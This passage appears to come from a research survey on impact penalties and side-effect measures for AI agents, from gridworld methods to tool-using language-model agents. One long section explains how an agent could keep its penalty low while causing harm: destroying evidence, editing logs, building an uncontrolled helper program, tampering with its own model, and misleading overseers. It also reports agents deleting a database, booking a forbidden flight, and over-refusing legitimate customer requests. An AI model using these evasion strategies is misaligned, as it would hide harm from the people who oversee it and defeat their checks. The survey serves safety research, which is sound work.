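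In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments too, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch under the inaction baseline, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. They warn, though, that penalising gains can get in the way of improvements people want. For example, an agent whose job is to build a bridge would be penalised for the many new things the bridge makes possible.

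### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues took a different starting point in their 2020 paper. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks the vase today, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore give the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks within reach:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) V_i(s)

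F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and β sets how much future tasks count. In the tests, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal, so V_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get from s to the goal state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every step before that, as if the task might end at any step.

The bonus suits an agent with a deadline. If the agent deletes backups tonight to free disk space, it loses some of the bonus tonight, because restoring last week's files is one of the tasks it has made impossible. It loses that amount whether or not anyone ever needs the files restored, so its reward still doesn't depend on what happens tomorrow.

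On its own, the bonus also gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi off the conveyor belt, in case a future task involves sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline. The agent gets credit for a future task only as far as it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. When there is no randomness, the value of each task becomes

min(V_i(s), V_i(b))

For every task that needs the sushi, V_i(b) is 0, so keeping the dish earns no bonus.

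With this change, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability in any world without randomness. It also adds an argument for why reachability is the right thing to measure. Because the incentives are the same, the method should also fail to penalize gains in power. The minimum neither rewards nor penalizes an agent for doing better than the baseline.

The experiments compared the bonus with a simpler one that rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. The figures are the average number of times per run that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect. In the coin puzzles, the agent collects coins while boxes block its way.

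| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Same, learned by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so in the coin puzzles the return-to-start agent lost its bonus anyway and pushed boxes against the walls. The future-task agent went around the boxes. But the exact calculation ran out of memory on a small grid with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could run on that grid, and its agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no bonus.

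### From gridworlds to SafeLife

These methods run out of memory because they keep track of routes between states. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a thousand states require a million values and a billion states require a billion billion. AUP needs a table or network for each auxiliary goal, however many states there are. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test world, concluded that both methods needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

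SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells to score points. The grid also contains green cells that don't affect the agent's reward. Small disturbances can spread a long way. After each run, the researchers compare the final state of the green cells with the state they would have reached if the agent had never acted.

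Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what was on the screen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. The agent then started learning its real task under the AUP penalty.

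The table compares the result with an agent that had the same training method, PPO, and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

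These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, though the agents were playing levels they had trained on. In another test on one task, with a new level for every run, agents with AUP still caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty.

The researchers also tried a cruder penalty that counts how many cells differ from the start, much like a short list of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables. In the task of removing red cells, and in the one with more green cells nearby, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did, though the agent earned less reward. Nothing else moved in those levels, so the agent caused every change. When yellow cells kept appearing on their own, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually scored nothing. Counting changes can therefore be the better method where only the agent is making changes, such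 as in a folder that nobody else is using.

One auxiliary goal was enough, which Turner and colleagues had not expected. Using four or eight did not bring the benefit that extra goals had brought in gridworlds, possibly because the networks learned the harder goals badly. The agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty weight was well above 0.5. The penalty also affects only what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

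*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) was another attempt in SafeLife to move beyond small grids. These experiments are now dated. Their agents were small networks that could move and change cells but could not read an email or send a payment.

### Agents that use tools

Researchers have since adapted these ideas to language models, mostly by dropping the part that was hardest to compute. Overman and Bayati, who adjust λ after each loss, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace each Q-value with an overseer's score.

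How well this works depends on how strongly the overseers penalize harmful actions. If a harmful action can gain at most B points over the cautious one, and the overseers' penalty for any harmful action is at least κ, then multiplying the penalty by a weight of B/κ is enough to stop all harmful actions. With B = 5 and κ = 5, the weight only has to be 1. If the overseers barely distinguish harmful actions from cautious ones and κ is 0.1, the weight has to be 50, which would probably also rule out most useful actions.

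The replacement also makes the penalty depend on overseers' opinions. In AUP, breaking the vase lowers the value of the flower goal even if nobody thinks the vase is important. When overseers' scores are used instead, a harm that no overseer recognises adds nothing to the penalty.

#### POLAR: can the agent undo it?

Language-model agents usually act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as a request to cancel a flight. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether such a call could be undone before the agent makes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. POLAR then looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each one:

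- An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in that rule, which is at most 1.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step, or one with effects outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. If the author is 95% confident that a booking can be changed back, with a loss of a tenth, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the plan also includes an email to a stranger, the score is 0. Ten irreversible calls therefore score the same as one, as with unreachability. This matters less for a veto than for a penalty, because the veto stops the first of the ten.

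Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, running each model 150 times in each setting. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the eighteen cases. The clearest gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.291 to 0.473. The two strongest models lost reward in five of their six cases, and in the shop Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.383 to 0.173. In the shop, POLAR most often refused calls for returns and exchanges, which are legitimate customer requests.

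Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. One version of POLAR accepted only exact reversals, and the airline rules didn't contain any, so it refused almost every call that would have changed a record. That version raised one model's reward by 0.087, versus 0.080 for the full version. Perhaps weak models make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all changes helps. We can't tell from this experiment whether POLAR made the agents safer, because nobody labelled the 1,745 refused actions as harmful or harmless, and task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

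#### People disagree about what is reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original classes, and 67 were more cautious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change before somebody reversed it and who would have the authority to reverse it. The right class for a tool can therefore depend on which office uses it.

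In their file experiments, an agent edits a document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. This deletes the colleague's paragraph, but a measure that uses the starting state as its baseline would give a deviation of zero, because the document is exactly as it was at the start. Merging the versions saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

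### What the measures take for granted

All these measures compare the agent's action with something that didn't happen, so they need a model of how the world works. In the 2019 gridworld tests, Turner and colleagues gave most of their agents a perfect model. The version of AUP that learned only from experience failed only the off-switch test, the one most relevant to keeping an agent under control. A model can also be wrong about what makes an action harmful. If the factory agent's model doesn't connect the lake with the town's drinking water, the agent will calculate that dumping solvent doesn't change its ability to achieve any auxiliary goal that depends on healthy people.

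The agent also needs a description of the world's state, and whatever the description omits is free to damage. In a gridworld it is a short list of squares. For office work, somebody has to write it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and defines the damage as a set:

unauthorised changes = changes the agent made − changes it was allowed to make

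Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs in which the agent achieved its goal. To get these figures, the researchers had to specify for every task which records and fields the agent could alter and whether it could notify anyone. The count doesn't measure severity, so a stray comment on a ticket and a confidential email to the wrong company each count as one unauthorised change.

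Even with full access to the records, a comparison can miss changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the programs that grade agents on two widely used tests. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last request, making four, the grader still passed the run because it matched each request to a coworker but didn't count the requests. WorkArena's form checker, when called once after submission, passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

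Leaving out requested work or entering a wrong value never produced a confirmed error of this kind. Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so the figures don't show how common such gaps are. But they do show the frame problem in ordinary software, since both graders check that the requested change happened and don't reliably check that nothing else changed. Adding one line to count the new records fixed each of the AppWorld tasks, but someone had to think of that check first. A general deviation measure is meant to catch side effects without anyone having to think of each check.

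The hardest part of using reachability, AUP and future tasks is estimating how much the agent could still achieve. SafeLife's agent spent a million steps learning to do this for one goal. An agent in a company can't try running the payroll a million different ways to learn how much harm deleting a spreadsheet would do.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) offers some hope that a program could estimate such values from text. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions influence the states it reaches later. The usual method counts how often each action leads to each state. This fails with text because a counting program treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, even though they describe the same one. Song and colleagues trained a network to give similar descriptions similar codes, then estimated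 empowerment from the codes. In a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the right answer, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

Song and colleagues also applied their method to web browsing and customer service, but there they could compare the estimates only with agents' performance. Empowerment is also too coarse to serve as a deviation measure by itself. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can stay the same if an agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable, so an agent could destroy a vase and offset the loss by gaining an unrelated option. Detecting this would require a separate estimate for each auxiliary goal, but Song and colleagues' method produces a single total.

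## How an agent can keep its penalty low and still do great harm

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to lower a number, which the agent may be able to do without causing less harm. Arbital's *low impact* points out that the more an imperfect penalty would restrict an agent, the more the agent gains by looking for ways around it.

### Advice with large effects

A message can do great damage while changing very little at first. If an agent persuades a city's engineer that a cracked bridge is safe, a penalty measured when the engineer signs the report would be close to zero, because only a few words on a page would differ. Measuring the penalty a year later would count the bridge's collapse, but it would also count the effects of honest advice, such as the repairs that follow a true warning. A penalty weighted heavily enough to stop the agent from giving false assurance might therefore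 also stop it from giving a true warning.

Armstrong and Levinstein have an even more basic problem with messages. Their measure compares the world with and without the agent, and a sensible message would normally appear only with it. Their first solution is an "unsafe output channel". If the agent stays off, another system sends a random message, so any message O has some chance of appearing either way. The penalty becomes

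R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means the agent is on, and V_w is a combination of facts about the world. The formula compares the world where the agent sent O with the world where the random system happened to send the same words. The effects of people reading O are the same in both, so they cancel out. If the agent also copied itself onto the city's computers, that effect doesn't cancel out, and the agent loses points for it.

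This closes every route except the message, which can still be very dangerous. For the bridge report, the message is the whole problem.

Their fix is to replace O with an announcement of success. Suppose the agent recommends one of 1,000 stocks to its owners, or a random system picks one if the agent stays off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that "the AI's advice was good". Call this announcement A. Without the agent, A has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The agent can raise that chance greatly, but the world after its success has to resemble the world after a lucky random pick.

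This rules out many harmful ways to succeed. The agent would lose points for sabotaging the other 999 companies, because sabotage hardly ever accompanies a lucky guess. It would also lose points for tricking the owners into making the announcement, because in the lucky worlds the stock really did win. But designers must use A only for this comparison, because telling the agent to bring about the announcement would give it a reason to fake one.

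The method works only when the task could plausibly succeed by luck. It suits choosing from a list of 1,000 stocks, but not writing a 100-letter message. A system printing random letters has only about a 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴¹ chance of producing any particular message of that length, so there would be no realistic lucky world to compare with.

Harm can also come after the announcement. Suppose the agent chooses from 1,000 drugs, and A means that its choice passed a one-year trial. If 2% of the drugs that pass cause liver damage ten years later, a lucky guess has a 2% chance of being one of them. If the agent recommends such a drug, the chance is 100%. The penalty includes this difference only if the designers measure people's liver health ten years later.

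For jobs that must have a huge effect, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two agents. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One agent, Alice, supplies the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, the vertical one. Each agent's goal counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact. But both agents are actually on, so the laser hits. Alice would still be penalized for hiding something in her coordinate that could do damage without Bob. The scheme fails if the agents can observe each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on.

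### Leaving no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of undetectability creates a different problem. It depends on how much evidence someone would need to tell whether the agent had ever run. In the formal version, an ideal observer reads randomly chosen data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, until the evidence favours one answer by more than 10 to 1. The less data this takes, the greater the agent's measured impact.

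An agent can therefore reduce its measured impact by destroying evidence. Suppose a million records survive, and any one of 1,000 of them would prove that the agent caused a poisoning. Someone reading at random would find one of these after about 1,000 records. If the agent deleted 990 of the 1,000, the search would take about 91,000 records. The measured impact would fall by a factor of about 90, although just as many people would have been poisoned.

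Armstrong and Levinstein make it harder for an agent to hide harm by giving the observer unlimited reasoning power and complete data about a slice of the future. Deleting a file wouldn't fool such an observer, because the victims would still be missing from their homes and jobs. But nobody can build this observer, so the agent has to estimate what the observer would conclude. Engineers would probably settle for comparing logs, and an agent that can edit the logs can hide its actions.

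If the penalty counts people's reactions, an agent can also lower it by hiding what it has done. *low impact* gives the example of an agent that has to paint every car pink. People noticing the new colour would add to the penalty, so the agent could interfere with their eyesight. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), an early account of attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner argues that the method discourages most behaviour people would object to. Bad behaviour makes people more likely to switch the agent off, which changes what the agent can achieve and so increases its penalty. Turner adds that the agent would still do small bad things if it were practically sure nobody would find out.

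Turner proposes a fix called *intent verification*, which gives the agent an extra penalty for any action that doesn't make its task more achievable than doing nothing would. An agent told to repair a database would then leave records of a poisoning alone, because deleting them doesn't help with the repair.

The rule works best when designers divide the agent's behaviour into very small actions. If "repair the database and tidy up" counts as one action, the agent can delete evidence as part of the tidying. Some concealment also helps with the task, since a repair may run faster with logging switched off. In other cases the rule may be too strict and stop the agent from warning the accounts department about a slow network, because the warning doesn't help with the repair. Turner accepts this possibility but prefers a rule that is too strict to one that is too lax.

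### Building a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), an essay on how one AI could build another without triggering an impact penalty, uses a robot in a long corridor to show what this measure can miss. The robot's task is to reach a blue button at the far end. Teleporters line the corridor, and entering one lets the robot jump anywhere from then on, which represents gaining great power. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

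If the robot is k moves from the nearest teleporter, the auxiliary goal is worth γᵏ⁺¹, because the robot needs k moves to get there and one more to jump. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 0.729 from two moves away and 0.81 from one. The robot starts two moves away, so stepping closer adds 0.081 to its penalty, before weighting. In this case, the penalty works if its weight is high, because the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter.

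Suppose there are parts nearby for a second robot. The first robot builds it while staying two moves from a teleporter, so the value of its auxiliary goal doesn't change. Then it does nothing, and its penalty stays at zero. The second robot enters a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and finishes the task. This beats walking to the button if the walk takes at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

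An agent repairing a database could similarly write a separate program with access to all the company's servers, without expanding the agent's own access. As Armstrong explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the agent would have to give up some control over the program. If the agent could order the program to do anything, the program's abilities would count as the agent's own. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to release a powerful program that it can't fully control.

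To count the helper's abilities as well, designers would first have to define a helper. Armstrong compares a helper to a boulder that the agent sets rolling. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had wanted to go somewhere else, and a simple helper that follows a fixed route is not very different.

The agent may not need a helper. If the robot could lock its steering so that it couldn't turn towards a teleporter, it could roll straight past every one without becoming more able to reach the red button. In general, an agent can reduce a penalty on what it is able to do by restricting its own future actions.

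#### Which penalties survive

How much a helper achieves depends on what the penalty counts and which baseline it uses. The table combines the results of two essays by Armstrong, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* and *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020).

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
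| Changes in a long list of facts | A helper removes the penalty | The penalty still works |
| Abilities the agent loses | A helper removes the penalty | The penalty still works |
| Abilities the agent gains | A helper removes the penalty | A helper removes most of the penalty |

With the stepwise baseline, there is nothing to penalise once the helper is running, because the agent does nothing from then on. The ordinary inaction baseline contains no helper. If the helper breaks a vase, the list of facts differs from that baseline, and the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Relative reachability therefore still limits this damage, but AUP loses much of its extra protection against gains in power.

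Krakovna, replying to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argues that rollouts and better auxiliary goals can detect the helper. Designers could reward the red button being pressed by anyone, or reward any state of the world except the one before the helper existed. A simulation with the helper would then give a different result from one without it, so the agent would be penalized for building the helper.

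Armstrong answers that the penalty must be larger for using the helper than for a safe plan. But an intelligent helper can control its effects very precisely, so using it might well carry the smallest penalty of any plan that gets the job done.

#### Turner's replies

The corridor is a counterexample to Turner's 2018 expectation that AUP would penalise an agent for building a powerful successor about as much as for becoming one. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", but thought it was a design fault that researchers could fix without specifying human values.

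One fix is to use the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal, which Turner had already suggested in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. A helper that makes the blue button easier to reach then increases the ability that the penalty measures, so the agent can't gain from the helper while keeping that ability constant.

Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the agent programs the helper to wait one turn before starting work if the agent finishes it on schedule, but to start immediately if the agent finishes it a turn late. Either way, the helper starts work on the same turn. At each stage of construction, the agent's prospects are therefore the same whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the penalty is zero.

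Krakovna objected that the repair also doesn't cover harm that doesn't involve power. An agent whose job is to design viruses might let one escape and cause a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't make the agent better at designing viruses, the agent isn't penalized for it, yet it loses points for reading a biology textbook because that could improve its designs.

### Tampering with the penalty

The agent usually calculates its penalty with its own model of the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein consider the case where it changes that model. Suppose the factory agent's model assigns a penalty of 50 to dumping solvent in the lake. The agent could first delete the lake from the model and then dump the solvent. The penalty is still 50 if the agent scores this whole plan with its present model. But if it scores the plan by predicting what the altered model will calculate afterwards, the penalty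 is 0, so the agent has an incentive to tamper with its model.

Designers therefore need to define the estimate by what it means, not as whatever number a certain computer produces. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this is easy to get wrong. If the definition covers the calculation but not the program that prepares the data, the agent can alter the data instead. In theory, an agent committed to low impact should make sure that any changes to itself preserve that commitment, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring.

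The agent could also change its observations instead of the model. Turner describes a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing. The device doesn't interfere with the real task, but when the agent pursues an auxiliary goal, the device shows it observations that keep its achievable score at the old level. Turner expects intent verification to block this, because building the device takes steps that don't help with the task.

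An agent can also lower its penalty by influencing the people who run the system. If they keep a list of consequences that don't count toward the penalty, the agent benefits from persuading them to add to it. With overseers like those in Overman and Bayati's method, the agent could benefit from convincing them that a harmful action is cautious.

A penalty can also stop working without any tampering. Suppose it counts how many of 1,000 variables an action affects. With a simple model, a safe plan might affect 10 of them and a harmful plan 400. A more accurate model also includes tiny effects, such as the slight gravitational pull of every moving object, so both plans affect all 1,000. The penalties are then equal and no longer influence the agent's choice. As *low impact* warns, such an agent could seem safe in training and become dangerous as it learned more. Measuring the size of each effect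 helps, except where small effects grow into large ones, as with the voter's breakfast.

### Many small effects

Penalizing each agent for its own effects can fail to prevent harm that many agents cause together. Each of the five million water heaters in the earlier example draws so little power that a penalty might reasonably leave it out, but together they cause a huge jump in demand. Limits on each agent work only if somebody sets them with the total in mind. For example, if the grid has 1 gigawatt to spare, each heater can use only 200 watts at that moment.

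An agent's penalty can miss a large effect if a backup would have caused the same effect anyway. Suppose two agents are draining a reservoir, and if either stops, the other will finish the job. Each measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would happen if it did nothing. The reservoir ends up empty either way, so each measures its impact as zero. According to *low impact*, Armstrong was the first to notice this problem, and a single agent might create it by building a backup of itself.

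Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist. In the reservoir example, each agent would then compare an empty reservoir with a full one, so the penalty would work again. But this doesn't help with the water heaters, because one heater has little effect by itself.

Indifference can even make things worse, because it lets Alice and Bob aim a laser together while each has almost no measured impact. Two agents that each ordered one ingredient of an explosive could also have low measured impacts. Armstrong and Levinstein call their suggestion a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

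Effects can also add up when one agent does many short jobs. Suppose an agent deletes 1% of a company's remaining archive every night. If the penalty compares the archive only with its state that evening, each night's penalty stays low, but after 100 nights only 37% of the archive is left. Operators could use the same baseline for the whole series, but predicting what would have happened without the agent gets harder over time.

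### How capable the agent has to be

An agent needs no cunning in the water heater case and little to persuade people, since even Williams and colleagues' small model learned to talk users out of trips. Training with a penalty can reinforce any behaviour that happens to keep the penalty low, whether or not the model understands why the behaviour works.

The helper in the corridor is much harder to build, since the agent has to predict how the penalty will change and program another machine accordingly. But an ordinary coding agent could avoid a penalty by accident. It might schedule a program to run overnight or pass work to another agent, and a penalty that covers only its own actions would miss any damage that program or agent caused. Operators can reduce this risk by measuring changes to the whole system, regardless of which program makes them.

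More capable agents can search through more plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets around the penalty. An agent that considers 20 random plans has about a 0.2% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers a million should find about 100. A penalty could therefore work well for years and then fail after an upgrade to the agent.

In 2018, Turner expected AUP to become more robust as agents became more capable, and fully robust somewhere below human-level intelligence. Weaker agents may not understand how their abilities are connected, so they estimate changes in those abilities badly. Better estimates should help, but Armstrong's examples give more reason to worry about capable agents. A person found ways around the penalty in a tiny grid world, and a capable agent in the real world would have far more ways to try.

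A penalty can be useful even if it doesn't stop every strategy. The agents in SafeLife caused fewer side effects with AUP than without it, though they had no way to build a helper. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was apparently trying to fix a credential problem, not to evade a measure of its impact. Even a crude penalty on deleting customer records might have prevented the deletion if the agent had first checked what the storage volume contained.

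*Low impact* also suggests using the measure to decide what people should check. Before acting, the agent would list the effects of its plan by size, and operators would review the largest. They might notice that a database repair involves taking control of forty of the accounts department's machines. They would be less likely to notice a misleading sentence about a cracked bridge, because it would be near the bottom of the list.

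## Deciding which side effects are acceptable

Operators who review an agent's largest effects first assume that larger effects are worse. When an agent makes an omelette, its largest effect is permanently using up three eggs, which its user wanted. A trace of peanut left on the work surface would come much later in the review, but it could kill a guest with a peanut allergy.

### Why size is the wrong quantity

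The agent that ran Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant chose a toxic reaction because its penalty depended only on the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 1 tonne of waste, 0.9 tonnes of it toxic, and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. By mass, the oxygen has five times the impact. If a toxic tonne counts as 10 and a harmless one as 0.01, the first reaction scores about 9 and the second 0.05, so the agent switches to the second. This fix is easy once somebody has supplied the two weights, but they represent how bad each kind of waste is for people, which nobody can work out from its mass.

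A penalty on size also discourages improvements. If the plant's agent found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no extra expense, people would want it to do so. The penalty would treat the captured gas as a departure from the baseline, so the agent would leave it in the air. Lindner and colleagues think such windfalls may be rare but that designers shouldn't ignore them. They describe a general deviation measure that leaves room for the difference between good and bad changes:

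d = Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(actual))

Each x is something that might matter, such as clean air. V_x measures how good a state of the world is in terms of x, and w_x is the weight given to x. The function f determines how gains and losses count. AUP uses the absolute value, so it penalises gains as much as losses. If f ignores gains, the agent can capture carbon without a penalty but has no reason to. If f rewards gains, the agent has a reason to capture carbon, but it can also use that reward to offset the penalty for poisoning a river.

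Another approach is to penalise only unnecessary effects. On AXRP, Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact that the agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective. This definition works for the eggs, but less well for the warehouse. The agent can't move 100 crates in 60 minutes without wrecking the fire door, so the damage is necessary. If the target were 97 crates, or the deadline 62 minutes, the same damage would be unnecessary. Whoever sets the target and the deadline therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which damage counts as necessary.

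Damage can be unacceptable even when the task requires it. The owner would probably rather have 97 crates and a working fire door than 100 crates and no door. Many unnecessary effects, such as slightly warming the room, don't matter to anyone.

### Can a penalty do without human values?

Impact penalties were appealing partly because designers might not have to tell the agent what people value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this is unlikely to work. He thinks it is hard to design a penalty that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the agent do worthwhile jobs.

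A penalty with only two of these properties is easier to imagine. Suppose a task is worth at most 1 point. A penalty of 1.01 for doing anything is objective and safe, but the agent would never act. A penalty of zero is objective and useful, but it prevents no side effects. A penalty calculated from a complete and correct account of human values could be safe and useful, but designers would need that account, which they were hoping to do without.

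In an example from Stuart Armstrong, which Krakovna discusses on AXRP, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it passes. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the owner may mind a great deal if it was special in some way. The two spills are physically almost identical, so a measure that ignores what people want will give them almost the same score, and the penalty will either prevent both or allow both. Krakovna isn't sure how good the example is, but largely agrees with Shah that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

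A spilled bucket is not a catastrophe, though, and an objective penalty might still prevent catastrophes. It would do so if

largest impact of any job people need < smallest impact of any catastrophe

Designers could then set a limit between the two. Turner was fairly hopeful about this in 2018, pointing out that nobody had yet described a goal that an agent with AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way, and that several problems with impact measures had looked impossible until somebody solved them. Shah suggested that designing a robot to care for elderly people might be an exception. The design might also teach somebody how to build a dangerous AI, so a penalty strict enough to prevent that could block the design. Armstrong's corridor example, where a robot builds a powerful helper at almost no penalty, later gave another reason to doubt that every catastrophe would have a large measured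 impact.

This disagreement matters less for narrow jobs. Moving crates or repairing a database changes very little, so designers can set a low limit on the size of an agent's effects and still get the work done. No such limit can allow a vaccine that reaches everyone on Earth and forbid a virus that does the same, because both change the world about as much. Even for narrow jobs, a low limit doesn't help prevent harm that starts small, such as harm from a misleading sentence about a cracked bridge.

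Krakovna replies to Shah that a penalty doesn't have to be independent of human values. Designers could put some information about human preferences into the description of the world or into the weights on different options, so that keeping a vase whole counts for more than keeping the dust where it was. The agent might not do exactly what people want, but it could still avoid disasters. Krakovna calls this "minimalistic value alignment". A rough approximation of human values can get thousands of small weights wrong and still be good enough if it gives very large weights to the things that keep people alive.

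If designers have to learn about human values anyway, perhaps they could learn them fully and drop the impact penalty. Krakovna is unsure about this objection, but suggests that a separate impact penalty would be easier to interpret. An inspector at the chemical plant could check whether the penalty gives toxic waste a sensible weight without understanding everything else the agent has learned.

### Where the missing values could come from

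#### Asking which features may change

The most direct way for an agent to learn which side effects are acceptable is to ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an agent's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent leaves every feature in the third group unchanged until the user gives permission.

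A user could lose patience with an agent that asked about everything, so the agent has to choose its questions. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others each involve moving a different box and opening the same door, and the slowest involves only opening that door. The robot would have no reason to touch a third box or a second door, whatever the user allowed. To find this out, it works out its best route under different combinations of permissions, and then asks only about features that at least one of those routes would change. That leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. These four features make 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of them because earlier results cover them.

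If the robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it chooses the one with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how much better it could have done by asking a different question. In tests with ten carpets in random places, the method did as well as an exhaustive search and took less computing time than that search as the number of features in the question grew.

Sometimes the agent starts without any plan it knows to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies how to find one by asking the user as few questions as possible. Suppose every route crosses a carpet, and the robot then has to either move a box or open a door. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot on the carpet, and a 60% chance each for the box and the door. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions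 on average, because a "no" rules out every route at once. Starting with the box or the door, because a "yes" is more likely, takes 2.24.

An agent using this method can also prove that no safe plan exists, and then stop and tell the user. The travel agent in Jiang and Tang's experiment had no safe plan left when it booked a forbidden flight.

The method's weakness is its list of features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings and that the user understands each feature. The agent can't ask about anything its model leaves out. A user can also approve a change without foreseeing its consequences, for example by letting a robot leave a door open and then losing the cat. The basic method also treats each permission as independent, though a user may accept open inside doors only if the front door is shut.

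#### Inferring preferences from how the world is arranged

An agent may be able to learn something about people's preferences without asking anyone, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past.

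The algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences, θ, that a person called Alice might have. For each set, it calculates how likely the present state s₀ would be:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

The sum covers every past that could have led to the present state. The algorithm chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely. Suppose Alice would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day if she didn't care about it. The vase would then have about a 4% chance of surviving 30 days (0.9³⁰). If she cares and always walks around it, it is certain to survive. An unbroken vase is therefore about 24 times as likely after 30 days if she cares, but only 1.1 times as likely after one day.

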